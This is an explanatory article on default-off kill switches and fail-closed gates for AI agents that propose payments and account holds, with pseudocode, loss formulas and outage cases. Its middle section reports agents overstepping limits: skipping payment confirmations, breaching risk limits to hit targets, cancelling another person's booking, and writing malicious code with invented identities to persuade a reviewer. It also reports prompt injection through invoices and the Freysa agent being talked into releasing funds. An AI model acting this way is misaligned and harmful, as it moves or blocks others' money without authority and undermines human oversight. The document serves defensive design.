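# Default-off kill switches for payments and holds in AI-driven financial workflows

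## What a default-off switch is and what it controls

A default-off switch is a software setting that permits one kind of action only while it is explicitly on. The software is not allowed to take that action before someone turns the setting on, or when the setting is missing, unreadable or expired. In finance, the actions that need such a switch are mostly those that move or block money.

These switches matter more as firms hand payments and holds to agents, software in which an AI model chooses the steps and calls tools such as a bank's payment interface. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes agentic AI as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards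 AI monitoring AI* reports that major banks increasingly use such systems in fraud detection and payments.

### Feature flags

A default-off switch is a special use of the feature flag, a common programming tool that turns code on or off without a new release. A programmer wraps a piece of code in a condition. Each time the program reaches that condition, it looks up the flag's value and takes one of two paths. The value may be stored in a configuration file, a database or a specialised service such as LaunchDarkly or Unleash, and an operator can alter the program's behaviour within seconds by changing it there.

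Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, sorts flags by how long they last and how often their value changes. Release flags let a team ship unfinished code turned off, and he expects most to disappear after a week or two. Operational flags let operators disable or degrade a feature when it misbehaves, and a few stay in place for years as "kill switches". A default-off switch for payments starts out off, like a release flag, but stays in the code for as long as the software can move money, like a long-lived operational flag.

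Starting a switch in the off position is ordinary practice. GitLab tells its developers to create each new flag disabled and to make sure nobody can reach the new code unless the flag is enabled. In payments, Salesforce's *PaymentsSettings* has an `enablePayments` field, false by default, that determines whether an organisation can use the company's payments product.

### The emergency stop, and two meanings of "on"

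Most kill switches that software companies sell are emergency stops, which halt an already permitted action when someone or something triggers them. Spotify's *What is a Kill Switch?* defines the term as a flag for "instant emergency deactivation" and recommends "feature on" as the default, so that the feature keeps running if the flag service fails. Casalboni (2026) gives the same advice for Unleash in *What is the difference between a dark launch and a kill switch?*, saying that the application should assume a component works unless someone has activated the switch.

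A default-off switch blocks every action until someone turns it on, whereas an emergency stop allows every action until someone uses it. Leaving a feature on by default is sensible for a search page or a panel of recommendations, which customers already use and would miss. A new power to send money should be off by default, so that nothing goes through before someone has decided whether the system should act. Turning the switch off again also stops new actions, so the same setting can serve as an emergency stop.

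Advice on naming flags shows the same difference. Casalboni (2026), in *How should I implement a kill switch for a critical production feature?*, warns against a flag called `new-recommendations-enabled`, because a bad cache or a lost connection would turn the feature off unexpectedly. He prefers `disable-recommendations`, with false as the default. A payment switch should behave in the way he warns against, because a lost connection should leave the agent unable to pay.

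Switch names can mislead because some products label the switch by what it stops and others by what it allows. "On" can therefore mean either that the system has stopped or that it is running. Both conventions appear among the settings in LaunchDarkly's *Kill switch flags*, CognitiveCart's *Kill-Switch* and the practitioner essay *Feature Flags for Payment Systems* (2026), and those from Salesforce and Casalboni.

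| Source | Setting | Effect when "on" |
|---|---|---|
| LaunchDarkly | Kill switch flag | The feature runs |
| Salesforce | `enablePayments` | The payments product is available |
| Casalboni | `disable-checkout-v2` | The new checkout stops |
| CognitiveCart | Kill-Switch | AI agents cannot complete purchases |
| *Feature Flags for Payment Systems* | `ops.disable_stripe_charges` | Charges through the provider Stripe stop |

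A single product can use both conventions. Airbnb's *Feature flags* lists one flag that begins with `KILLSWITCH_` and another that ends in `_ENABLED`, both disabled by default. Enabling the `KILLSWITCH_` flag turns off a newer behaviour, while enabling the other turns on a newer engine.

In *What is a kill switch in software development?*, Østhus (2023) gives code examples of a release flag and a kill switch that differ only in the flag's name and an exclamation mark, which means "not" in code. He explains that if a team relabels a release flag as a kill switch without changing the code, it must keep the "kill switch" enabled to keep the feature running. An engineer who reads that label during an incident could easily do the opposite of what she intends. From here on, "on" means that the system may act and "off" means that it may not, whatever a product calls its switch.

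### Permission as the starting point

The principle behind default-off is older than feature flags. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults", defined as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the system identifies the conditions under which someone may have it.

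They give two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will not think hard enough about every object, and denying access is safer for the ones they neglect. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they soon notice. A faulty mechanism that lists exclusions tends to admit people it should keep out, which can go unnoticed in normal use. Payment errors are similar, since a supplier will report a missing payment but may not report a duplicate.

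A control fails closed if the action stops when the control breaks, and fails open if the action still goes ahead. A default-off switch fails closed, while Spotify's kill switch, which defaults to "feature on", fails open.

A system that fails closed can still cause harm. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder were tacitly thinking of systems whose purpose is to use information. Refusing someone a file leaves her no worse off than before she asked, but refusing her control over a machine may leave her much worse off. His example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which the pilots tried and failed to override the anti-stall software. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *fail secure* as staying secure during a failure, even if damage may result, and *fail safe* as preventing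 damage to specified property or life, even if security may be compromised. The harm from refusing a payment falls somewhere between that of refusing a file and refusing control of an aircraft. The money stays where it was, which is usually a recoverable position, though not for an employee whose wages were in the payment. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves thought their principles worked best as warnings and did not offer them as absolute rules.

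A switch also has to be hard, meaning that ordinary code outside the model enforces it and no output from the model can change or override it. An instruction telling the model not to pay anyone is not a hard switch, because it works only if the model complies.

A hard switch need not be hardcoded. An authorised person may be able to turn it on while the system runs, as long as the model cannot. Romitelli (2026), in *I Hardcoded the Kill Switch*, describes a more rigid design. His chat assistant for recruiters kept interrupting their work with clarifying questions, so he made the questions depend on two values, one in the source code and one in the system's configuration, both of which had to be true. With the value in the code set to false, changing the configuration could not bring the questions back without a code edit, a review and a new deployment. He had come to regard "off by default"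 as only a suggestion in a company with many services and environments.

### The steps of a payment

A company's payment to a supplier goes through roughly five steps, although some systems merge them or use other names.

1. Proposal: a clerk or an agent draws up an instruction with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date.
2. Approval: a person with authority over the money agrees to the instruction, or a rule set by such a person does the job.
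3. Submission: the company's system sends the instruction to a bank or payment provider, either singly or in a file with many others.
4. Acceptance: the bank checks the instruction, including whether the account has the funds, and takes it on for execution.
5. Settlement: money passes between the payer's bank and the payee's bank and discharges what one owes the other. With some instant payments the payee can spend the money within seconds and the banks settle among themselves later.

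Until a company submits a payment, the payment is only a record in the company's database, and the company can delete it. After submission, the payment is in flight, and stopping it depends on the bank and the payment system's rules. It stays in flight until finality, the point after which the sender can no longer revoke it. The system's rules set that point, which may be acceptance, settlement or some other moment. A switch inside the company's software can therefore hold back only payments the company has not yet submitted.

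### Four kinds of hold

A hold is a temporary block on money or an account. The term covers several practices that have little else in common.

- A card authorisation hold arises when, for example, a hotel asks a guest's card issuer to confirm that the guest can pay. The issuer sets the amount aside and the guest cannot spend it elsewhere, although no money has moved. Later the hotel claims the final sum, or the reservation lapses.
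- A hold on deposited funds delays the use of money that a customer has paid in, typically by cheque. The deposit may already appear in the balance, but the bank keeps the customer from drawing on it until the risk of the cheque bouncing has passed.
- A fraud delay stops a single outgoing payment before it leaves, so that someone can question the payer or look into the payee. It ends when the firm releases the payment or refuses it.
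- An account freeze blocks an account as a whole, sometimes for incoming money too. It may follow a court order, a sanctions listing or the firm's own suspicion, and it often has no fixed end.

Card authorisations and deposit holds mostly follow fixed rules and end on a timetable. Fraud delays and freezes more often depend on a judgement about a particular customer or payment, which a firm might hand to an AI model. A freeze has a much wider effect than the others because it affects the customer's rent and wages as well as the transaction that triggered it.

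### What makes an action high-consequence

An agent in a finance department does many things that need no switch, such as reading invoices, because repeating them does no harm. Paying an invoice twice costs money. *Feature Flags for Payment Systems* draws the same contrast between releases, noting that a bad one means a broken page in an ordinary application but can mean double charges or lost transactions in a payment system.

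A limit on single payments does not limit the total loss, because a thousand wrong payments of €50 cost as much as one of €50,000. Software can send those thousand payments before anyone has looked at the first, and an instant payment may be final within seconds.

Payments and holds can also be hard to undo. A company that has paid the wrong account may depend on the recipient's goodwill, or on a court, to get the money back. Someone can lift a hold with a click, but that does not undo the rent payment the customer missed in the meantime. Romitelli bases his rule on recoverability. He considers a setting that operators can change at any time enough for slow answers or imperfect rankings, but says that behaviour that blocks people's work or damages their trust should need a code change to return.

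Payments and holds also affect third parties. The supplier or account holder did not choose the software, probably does not know a switch exists, and bears some of the harm if it is set wrongly.

### An agent with two switches

Suppose that a company buys from several hundred suppliers and also keeps balances for its own customers, who can withdraw them. It installs an agent that reads invoices and fraud alerts and proposes payments and holds. Between the agent and the systems that carry out its proposals stands a gate, a piece of ordinary code that checks switches and limits. At installation the gate has these settings:

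```
PAYMENTS_ENABLED = false
HOLDS_ENABLED = false
```

`PAYMENTS_ENABLED` controls whether the agent's payment proposals can go on to the bank. `HOLDS_ENABLED` controls whether the agent can delay a customer's withdrawal or freeze a customer's account. The example excludes card authorisations and deposit holds, which card issuers and banks handle. With a single switch for the whole agent, the company could not let it pay invoices without also letting it freeze customers' accounts. Commercial flag services can supply the machinery for either design, according to a conference talk published by AI Engineer (2026), but the company still has to define in its application what each flag controls.

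The agent receives an invoice for €4,200, compares it with the purchase order and drafts a payment. The gate checks `PAYMENTS_ENABLED`, which is false, and sends nothing to the bank. The draft goes to a clerk in accounts payable, who can check it and pay the supplier the way the company did before it had an agent. If the switch had been on, the invoice would still have needed approval and had to fall within the company's limits, because the switch allows a type of action but does not approve individual payments.

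That afternoon, a fraud alert shows that a customer's bank details changed a few minutes before a large withdrawal request. The agent recommends a delay. Because `HOLDS_ENABLED` is also false, the gate places no hold, and the recommendation appears on the screen of a fraud analyst who has the authority to stop the withdrawal. The agent still reads, drafts and recommends as it would with the switches on. But if the analyst doesn't get to the alert in time, the withdrawal goes out.

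## Why the default matters when a model proposes the action

With both switches off, the company's agent can draft a payment or recommend a hold, and a person carries it out. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that spend money, grades autonomy in finance from level 0, where the software only advises, to level 3, where it runs a whole financial operation and people set only its goals and constraints. Turning on `PAYMENTS_ENABLED` moves the agent from level 0 to level 1 or 2, depending on how many payments still need a person's approval.

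Software has long paid bills without anyone approving each one. A standing order, for example, pays the same sum to the same account every month. According to Mao and colleagues, the new element is the combination of automatic payment with a language model's open-ended reasoning, tools that may not be trustworthy, and attacks written in ordinary language. Such an agent works out whom to pay, and how much, from whatever it has just read.

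### Why an instruction not to pay is not enough

The simplest way to keep an agent from paying is to write "do not send money" in its instructions, which usually works but isn't guaranteed to. The model receives both the instructions and the invoice it is reading as text, and it produces its next step from all of that text together.

Freysa, an AI agent in a public game in 2024, held about $50,000 in cryptocurrency under instructions never to transfer it. Players paid a fee to try to persuade it to break that rule. After 482 attempts, one player got the agent to release the entire prize, which PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI's Achilles' Heel, Experts Say* put at about $47,000. The contest was staged, and a security executive interviewed by PYMNTS thought that AI systems used in finance had safeguards that would have blocked the winning message. Those safeguards would have to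 be separate from the instruction, which did not prevent the transfer.

Most language models also choose each word partly at random, so an agent may decline a payment in one run and propose it in the next. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) gave fourteen models the same messages twice, once with nothing between the model and the payment tool and once with a check that could refuse a transfer. In 1,220 of 68,970 pairs, or 1.8%, the model requested a payment in only one of the two runs. The check could act only after the model made a request, so it does not explain the difference. An agent that behaves well in a single test may therefore behave differently when given the same invoice again.

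### How often agents break rules in tests

A model can skip payment confirmation even when no attacker is involved. *Beyond Task Success* (Huang, Chua and Wang, 2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 routine requests, such as adding a card or completing a purchase, and ran each request five times per model, for 90,000 runs in all. In the correct sequence for a purchase, the system asks the user to confirm before it processes the payment. Ten of the models sometimes skipped this step when a phrase such as "Process my payment" seemed to make confirmation unnecessary, while the other eight never skipped it.

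Most of the ten models rarely skipped the confirmation. GPT-4.1 completed every purchase, and its score of 99.96% for following the steps in order implies that it left out the confirmation in four or five of 1,250 purchase runs. A company that checked only whether its payments had succeeded would not have noticed the missing confirmations.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, found much higher rates when a rule stood in the way of a target. They tested eight models on 828 cases in simulated settings that included managing a portfolio, giving credit advice and setting wages. Each model acted through tools, so the researchers could record what it did as well as what it wrote. Depending on the model, 8.5% to 40.6% of actions broke a rule. In about a third of the cases, nobody asked for a breach and the agent only had a target to meet. In those cases, the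 rates were 10.1% to 29.5%.

One of their results particularly weakens the case for relying on written instructions. A portfolio agent was given a limit on how much of a risky asset it could hold. None of the eight models tested exceeded the limit when the user asked outright for it. But when the agent had only a return target, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of their actions, and two more did so in over 30%. A company that tested its agent by asking it to break the rule would have concluded that the rule worked.

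Ling and colleagues designed their cases so that targets conflicted with rules, and none of the settings is an accounts payable department, so these percentages are a poor guide to routine invoice work. The study also ran some agents for 30 rounds with rising targets, and a few that complied at first began to break rules later, so a clean record in the first week after a launch may not predict later compliance.

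Outsiders can steer an agent through the documents it reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A fraudster might hide a sentence in an invoice telling the agent to use a different bank account. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. The attackers could see the agent's full conversation, which a fraudster writing to an accounts department normally couldn't.

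*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of similar attacks, reports a higher average. Attackers compromised 19.6% of runs when another model judged the outcome and 15.4% under a simpler automatic test. Newer or more capable models were not consistently harder to compromise, so a company cannot rely on its next model upgrade to solve the problem.

Uchibeke's test, which counts transfers in a simulated bank, is the closest of these to a real payment desk. Uchibeke collected 4,371 attacks from a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool and replayed them against models that included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The relevant figures come from the three contest levels where the bank's policy allowed some payees and forbade all others.

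| Outcome with no check on the model's transfers | Runs |
|---|---|
| Attack replayed | 76,842 |
| Model requested a payment | 28,543 |
| Payment went through | 28,521 |
| Payment went to a forbidden payee | 140 |

Most of the 28,543 requests named the approved payee, which the instructions permitted, so not all of them count as successful attacks. The 140 forbidden payments amount to about one in 550 runs, or about one in 200 of the runs in which money moved. Five of the fourteen models made none. The true number of bad payments could be higher, because every run began with an attack and Uchibeke did not judge whether the approved payee was owed the money. Uchibeke's company sells the kind of check that the study promotes, but the counts come from executed transfers and involve no judgement by a person or a model.

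The 140 were also clustered. One contestant's session accounted for 67. A group of attempts containing a forged message claiming the payee had already passed verification accounted for 112. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so the next payments are likely to go wrong too.

At another level of the contest, the instructions told the model to call the transfer tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. Uchibeke ran these attacks without the guard, and 5,362 of 22,320 runs moved money. Uchibeke does not count this as a weakness in the models, which were told to make the call. For a company, the danger is in the design, because staff may write an agent's instructions assuming that a control exists, and the control may be missing when the agent runs.

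### Attempts, actions and losses

Reports from outside the laboratory mostly concern agents that gained access or took an action they should not have, and seldom mention lost money. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The assistant moved him from fourth to third by cancelling the place of the member ahead of him, and could not undo the cancellation. The man had authority over only his own booking. The gym presumably never meant to let members cancel one another's bookings, but its booking system did not check who was cancelling.

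The same SC Media commentary reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 122 evaluation runs of agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the most serious, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. None of the 19 caused real-world harm.

In October 2026 large American banks began blocking outside agents that customers had let into their accounts, often by handing over their login details. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* summarises Axios reporting that some of these agents appeared to have gone beyond their users' instructions. Axios gave no number of affected accounts and identified no confirmed losses, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The chief executive of the broker Charles Schwab said his firm was blocking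 attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, though many of these access attempts may have come from customers who wanted help with their budgets. A senior official told Axios that it is hard to distinguish an agent that a customer has authorised from one that has gone astray, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026).

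Money is known to have been lost in only one of these cases, Freysa, where players had paid for the chance to win it. The tests are good reason to expect that an agent will sometimes propose a payment it should not. They provide little evidence of how much such payments have cost anyone so far, so a company has to estimate its own exposure.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it

A simple formula gives the value of the wrong payments that an agent can send before a stop takes effect:

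```
loss = actions per minute
       × share wrong
       × average value
       × minutes to detect, decide and take effect
```

Suppose an agent sends 60 payments a minute, 1% of them are wrong, and the average payment is $2,000. Someone notices after 20 minutes, the people in charge take 10 more to agree to stop it, and the stop takes another minute to reach every part of the system. The loss over those 31 minutes is 60 × 0.01 × $2,000 × 31, or $37,200. If every payment is wrong, the loss is $3.72 million.

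The 1% is an assumption, since none of the tests above measured errors in a live payments department. Errors in software often share a cause, so the case in which every payment is wrong is plausible, even though an average error rate would hide it. A corrupted supplier file could misdirect every payment in a batch, and the two models that broke the portfolio limit more than nine times in ten did so on one particular kind of task.

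Small faults can also become expensive because they are hard to notice. If 1% of its payments are wrong, the agent in the example loses $1,200 a minute, or $3.72 million in 3,100 minutes (just under 52 hours). A fault that duplicates one payment in a hundred could easily go unreported for that long, such as from Friday evening to Sunday night.

The formula counts all money sent, including any the company may later recover. It also treats the rate and the average value as constant, though an attacker would try for the largest payment the system allows. The same multiplication works for wrongful holds, but the "value" is the harm to each customer, which is much harder to estimate in money.

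A default-off switch keeps the number of actions per minute at zero until someone enables payments, so the loss is zero whatever the other numbers are. This protects the company, for example, while engineers are still connecting the agent to the bank and nobody is watching the alerts. It also protects the company if the setting goes missing. With only an emergency stop, the company is exposed as soon as it installs the agent, and if the stop is broken, there is no limit on how long the exposure can last.

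Once someone turns the switch on, the default no longer reduces losses from the agent's mistaken payments. The company then depends on limits and on how quickly it can stop the agent. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the example.

| Situation | Loss if 1% are wrong | Loss if all are wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switch off | $0 | $0 |
| Switch on, stopped after 31 minutes | $37,200 | $3,720,000 |
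| Switch on, stopped after 5 minutes | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Switch on, at most 10 payments a minute | $6,200 | $620,000 |
| Switch on, at most $50,000 in total until a person renews the limit | $500 | $50,000 |

The cap on the total does best, and it is the only limit in the table that doesn't depend on someone noticing a problem. However, it also stops correct payments once it is reached. At 60 payments a minute of $2,000 each, the agent reaches the $50,000 cap in 25 seconds. A company that normally pays out $120,000 a minute would have to set the cap far higher and accept a larger possible loss. One that pays a few dozen invoices a day could keep the cap low with little disruption.

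### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

The default still matters when a person approves each payment, because reviewers can miss errors. In August 2020, three people at Citibank reviewed and approved a transaction that sent out nearly $900 million by mistake. No AI was involved. The account below follows the Second Circuit's opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022).

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in accrued interest. Some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Citibank needed to rebuild its record of the old loan without them. In Flexcube, the bank's loan software, the easiest way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. Staff would then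 direct the principal, about $894 million, to a "wash account" that kept the money inside the bank.

Most payments that Citibank processed in Flexcube went to outside parties, so the software sent money out unless staff suppressed that option. To suppress it, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, but they entered it in only one. The bank required one person to enter such a transaction, a second to check it and a senior manager to give final approval. All three believed that the single field was enough, and the principal went to the lenders along with the interest.

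Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the principal back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but others kept more than $500 million, according to the law firm Choate (2022). Revlon was in such trouble that its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value, so a lender that returned $100 in cash would have been left with a claim worth $20 to $30.

In February 2021 a federal district court ruled that the lenders could keep the money. It relied on a New York rule, discharge for value, which in some circumstances lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt. The Second Circuit vacated that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not due for another three years. By mid-December, 28 months after the error, Citibank had settled with all ten remaining lenders (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11,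 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020).

All three reviewers approved the payment because they misunderstood the software in the same way, and a fourth reviewer with the same belief would probably have approved it too. The default made this misunderstanding so costly. If Flexcube had kept money in the bank whenever a field was blank, the same oversight would have left the principal with Citibank and, at worst, delayed the interest.

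A limit on outgoing money, set a little above the expected interest, would have helped Citibank. A switch for the whole payment system would not have helped, because the bank meant to pay interest that afternoon, so the switch would have been on. The same applies when an agent proposes the payments. A clerk who reviews 60 proposals a minute has one second for each. She sees a payee and an amount, and may not know what the software will do with a field the agent left empty.

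### When failing closed is the better choice

When a control breaks, the company no longer knows whether a proposed payment would have passed it. Failing closed is the better choice if the expected harm of letting a wrongful action through exceeds the expected cost of delaying a legitimate one:

```
p × L > (1 − p) × D
```

Here *p* is the chance that the action is wrongful, *L* is the harm that remains after any recovery, and *D* is the harm from delaying a legitimate action until the control works again or a person takes over.

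For an ordinary supplier invoice, the expected harm from paying immediately usually exceeds the cost of a short delay. Suppose a $2,000 payment has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the company would recover half of a wrong payment. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1,000, or $10. Paying a day late might cost $1, counting interest and the supplier's annoyance, so the company should wait. The 1% is probably too low, since whatever broke the control, such as a database failure, may also have given the agent bad data.

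For a treasury payment, however, failing closed can be the worse choice. Suppose the company must send its broker $500,000 in collateral by five o'clock, or the broker will sell some of the company's investments at a loss of $40,000. The broker is a long-standing partner and would return money sent in error, so a wrong payment would cost perhaps $5,000 in interest and staff time. With the same 1% chance of error, the expected cost of paying is $50 and the expected cost of delay is $39,600. Failing closed would be better only if the agent were wrong more than eight times out of nine.

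The company should still block the agent's payments when the control is down if a treasurer can send the collateral by hand. The delay then takes a few minutes of her time, worth perhaps $25, so failing closed is again the cheaper option. But she has to know that the switch has failed, have her own access to the bank, and be at her desk at 4:30 p.m.

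## How the switch is read, and what happens when it cannot be read

The treasurer in the last example can send the collateral by hand only if she knows that the gate has refused the agent's payment, and why. If a colleague turned the switch off at noon, she should talk to him before paying. If the database that holds the switch has crashed, she can go ahead. The gate sends nothing in either case, so it has to record a reason with each decision.

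### One evaluation, step by step

The gate evaluates the switch every time the agent proposes a payment or a hold.

1. It fetches the settings, with a time limit so that a slow database cannot keep the proposal waiting indefinitely.
2. It checks the source, because a copy from a test system may well have payments turned on.
3. It checks the age of the copy, meaning the time since the master copy last confirmed it.
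4. It checks the type and the value. Only the boolean value true counts as on, and the text "true" or the number 1 does not.
5. It combines the value with other conditions, such as a switch for the whole agent and an expiry time.
6. It logs the reason and returns permit or refuse.

In pseudocode, with assumed limits of two seconds for the read and 60 seconds for the age:

```
function may_act(action, party, now):
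    try:
        s = read_settings(timeout = 2 seconds)
        require s.source == "production"
        require 0 <= now - s.confirmed_at <= 60 seconds

        for name in ["AGENT", action, party]:
            p = s.permissions[name]
            require p.enabled is the boolean true
            require now < p.expires_at

        write_log("permit", action, party)
        return PERMIT

    catch any error e:
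        try_to_log("refuse", action, party, e)
        return REFUSE
```

Here `party` is the supplier the agent would pay or the customer whose money it would hold. `require` raises an error unless its condition is true, and looking up a name that doesn't exist also raises an error. Only one line returns PERMIT, and the program reaches it only after every check has passed, so an unforeseen error ends in a refusal.

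The gate also blocks an action if it can't write to the log first. Otherwise, a company could send money without a record of why the gate allowed it. Some companies may find this rule too strict, since a full disk would stop payments.

### Eight inputs and their outcomes

The table compares this strict gate with a lax one, which defaults to true when it can't read the value, converts text to a boolean without checking its content, and ignores age and expiry.

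| What the gate finds | Strict gate | Careless gate |
|---|---|---|
| true, fresh and unexpired | Permit | Permit |
| false | Refuse | Refuse |
| No value | Refuse | Permit |
| Misspelt name | Refuse | Permit |
| The text "false" | Refuse | Permit |
| Service timeout | Refuse | Permit |
| Stale cached true | Refuse | Permit |
| Expired permission | Refuse | Permit |

The two gates agree on true and false, the values a tester is most likely to try. They differ on everything else.

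Many languages treat any non-empty text as true, including the text "false". In Python, `bool("false")` returns `True`. This easily causes errors with environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program at startup, always as text. Romitelli avoids the error by comparing the text with "true" and treating everything else as off, including "1" and "yes". A gate that reads an environment variable should make that comparison once and pass on a proper boolean.

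A misspelt name affects the two gates differently. Suppose an engineer writes `PAYMENT_ENABLED` in the gate's code, while the operators' setting is `PAYMENTS_ENABLED`. With the strict gate, payments stay off when the operators turn them on, and somebody complains the same day. With the careless gate, payments work from the start, and the operators find the mistake only when they try to turn payments off.

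### The fallback value

Many companies read their switches through a library supplied by a flag service. Such a library asks the programmer for a fallback, the value it returns when it can't obtain the real one. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, a specification for reading flags in the same way from any vendor, makes the fallback a required argument. A programmer might write either of these lines:

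```
getBooleanValue("payments-enabled", false)
getBooleanValue("payments-enabled", true)
```

Both lines return the flag's actual value when the library can read it. If the read fails, the first returns false and the second returns true. This one-word difference turns a default-off switch into a default-on one, and a test will reveal it only if the test makes the read fail.

The fallback also applies in more situations than a programmer may expect. Under OpenFeature, evaluating a flag must never stop the program with an error, and the library must return the fallback after any failure. It should do the same when the flag has the wrong type, so if the fallback is true, an operator who stores the text "false" instead of the boolean leaves payments on. The library also returns the fallback every time if nobody has connected it to a flag service. If the fallback is true, a new server on which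 someone forgot that step would start paying invoices even though nobody had turned payments on.

A fallback of true can get into payment code when a programmer copies the line from the code for a search page, where staying on during an outage is sensible. Automation can also introduce one. LaunchDarkly's *Maintaining fallback values* warns that fallbacks can go stale and cause incorrect behaviour during an outage. One remedy it describes is a build step that derives each flag's fallback from its current setting, so that a flag which is off gets its "off" value. If that step copied the current value of a payment switch that was on, it would write true into the next release. LaunchDarkly's sample code makes flags whose names begin with `release-` fail closed, but a flag called `payments-enabled` would not match that rule. The company should keep its payment and hold switches out of any such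 step and fix their fallbacks at false.

Even when the fallback is correct, the treasurer can't tell from a plain false value whether a colleague chose it or the read failed. OpenFeature has a second set of functions that return the value with a reason and, after a failure, an error code. It calls this extra information "best effort" because not every flag service can supply it.

The specification also advises libraries against logging each evaluation, because a busy program that repeatedly looks up a missing flag could flood its own log. The gate therefore has to log each evaluation itself. At 60 proposals a minute, it would write 86,400 lines a day, a modest amount for a server. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events* gives standard names for the main fields, including the reason, the error message and the service that supplied the flag. The company would add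 the invoice or customer number.

### When the cached value is true

A fallback of false does not protect against every outage, because flag libraries keep the last settings they received in memory. According to LaunchDarkly's *SDK Implementation*, the company's library returns the fallback only before it has initialised or when the flag doesn't exist. Otherwise it uses its cached copy. ConfigCat, another flag service, also keeps using its last copy when a refresh fails. If the connection breaks while payments are on, turning them off in the dashboard does not stop them.

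During an outage, copies of the same program can also read different values for the switch. LaunchDarkly explains that programs already running keep the last known value, while newly started ones return the fallback until they connect. Suppose a company runs four copies of its gate with payments on, and one restarts during the outage. Three copies still permit payments and the fourth refuses them, so whether an invoice is paid depends on which copy receives it.

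Flag services sometimes fail. On 20 October 2025, a major outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted LaunchDarkly's flag management and its delivery of flags to customers' programs, LaunchDarkly reported. One customer, the incident-management company FireHydrant, could not evaluate flags when LaunchDarkly became unreachable at 19:20 UTC, according to FireHydrant's *Service Status Update* (2025). During a smaller, 12-minute fault on 26 August 2026, servers opening new connections met more errors while existing connections were unaffected, according to LaunchDarkly's *Flag delivery errors in Streaming API* (2026). A gate that restarted during that fault might therefore have had only its fallback to use.

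Applications do not always reconnect when the service recovers. After another incident, LaunchDarkly told customers in *Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate* that they might have to restart their applications, because some copies of the library had logged messages such as "giving up permanently". A gate in that state could keep permitting payments after an operator had turned them off on a working dashboard.

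The age check in the pseudocode handles all these cases, provided the gate can determine its copy's age. OpenFeature's *Provider* includes "CACHED" and "STALE" among the reasons a flag service may attach to a value, but the company can't count on receiving them. Storing the time inside the flag is safer. OpenFeature lets a flag hold a structure, not just true or false, so the payment flag can contain both the setting and the time the master copy last confirmed it. A small program next to the master copy updates that time every 20 seconds. If the connection breaks, new times stop arriving, and the gate refuses payments once the last one is more than 60 seconds old.

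### Where to keep the value

A company can write the switch's value into the code, set it in an environment variable, or store it in a database or a feature-flag service. Where the value is stored determines how long payments continue after someone turns them off.

| Place | When "off" reaches every running process | What an outage does |
|---|---|---|
| Code | After a new release | The gate keeps its value, and nobody can change it if the release system is down |
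| Environment variable | After every process has restarted | The gate keeps its value until it restarts |
| Database, read for every proposal | At the next proposal | The read fails and the gate refuses |
| Flag service, polled | After the next refresh, plus any delay from caches on the way | Running gates keep the last value, and new ones use the fallback |
| Flag service, pushed | Usually within seconds | Same as for polling |

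Hard-coding the switch suits a power that nobody should turn on casually, but it makes a poor emergency stop because changing it requires a release. *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (tianpan.co) estimates that a release takes from minutes to tens of minutes. If the switch is an environment variable, a program receives its copy when it starts, so an operator who turns payments off must also restart every process. Any process she misses continues with payments enabled.

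With polling, each process fetches the latest settings at regular intervals. ConfigCat's *Polling Modes & Caching* lists a default interval of 60 seconds, which a company can shorten to one second. With pushed updates, the service keeps a connection open and sends each change as it happens. LaunchDarkly recommends this method and advises against polling except where pushing doesn't work.

In the earlier example of 60 payments a minute averaging $2,000, suppose four copies of the gate share the work equally, so each sends one payment every four seconds. An operator turns payments off at 14:00. If the copies poll every minute and next refresh 10, 20, 40 and 50 seconds later, they run for a combined 120 seconds after the decision and send 30 more payments, worth $60,000. If a pushed update instead reaches all four in two seconds, they send two more payments, worth $4,000.

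Caches between the dashboard and the gate add to the delay. tianpan.co gives rough figures of 0.2 seconds for the dashboard to record a change, one to three seconds for the service to copy it between regions, up to 60 seconds for a content delivery network to drop the old copy, and up to 60 more before the next poll. In the worst case, the total is a little over two minutes, during which the agent in the example could send about $246,000.

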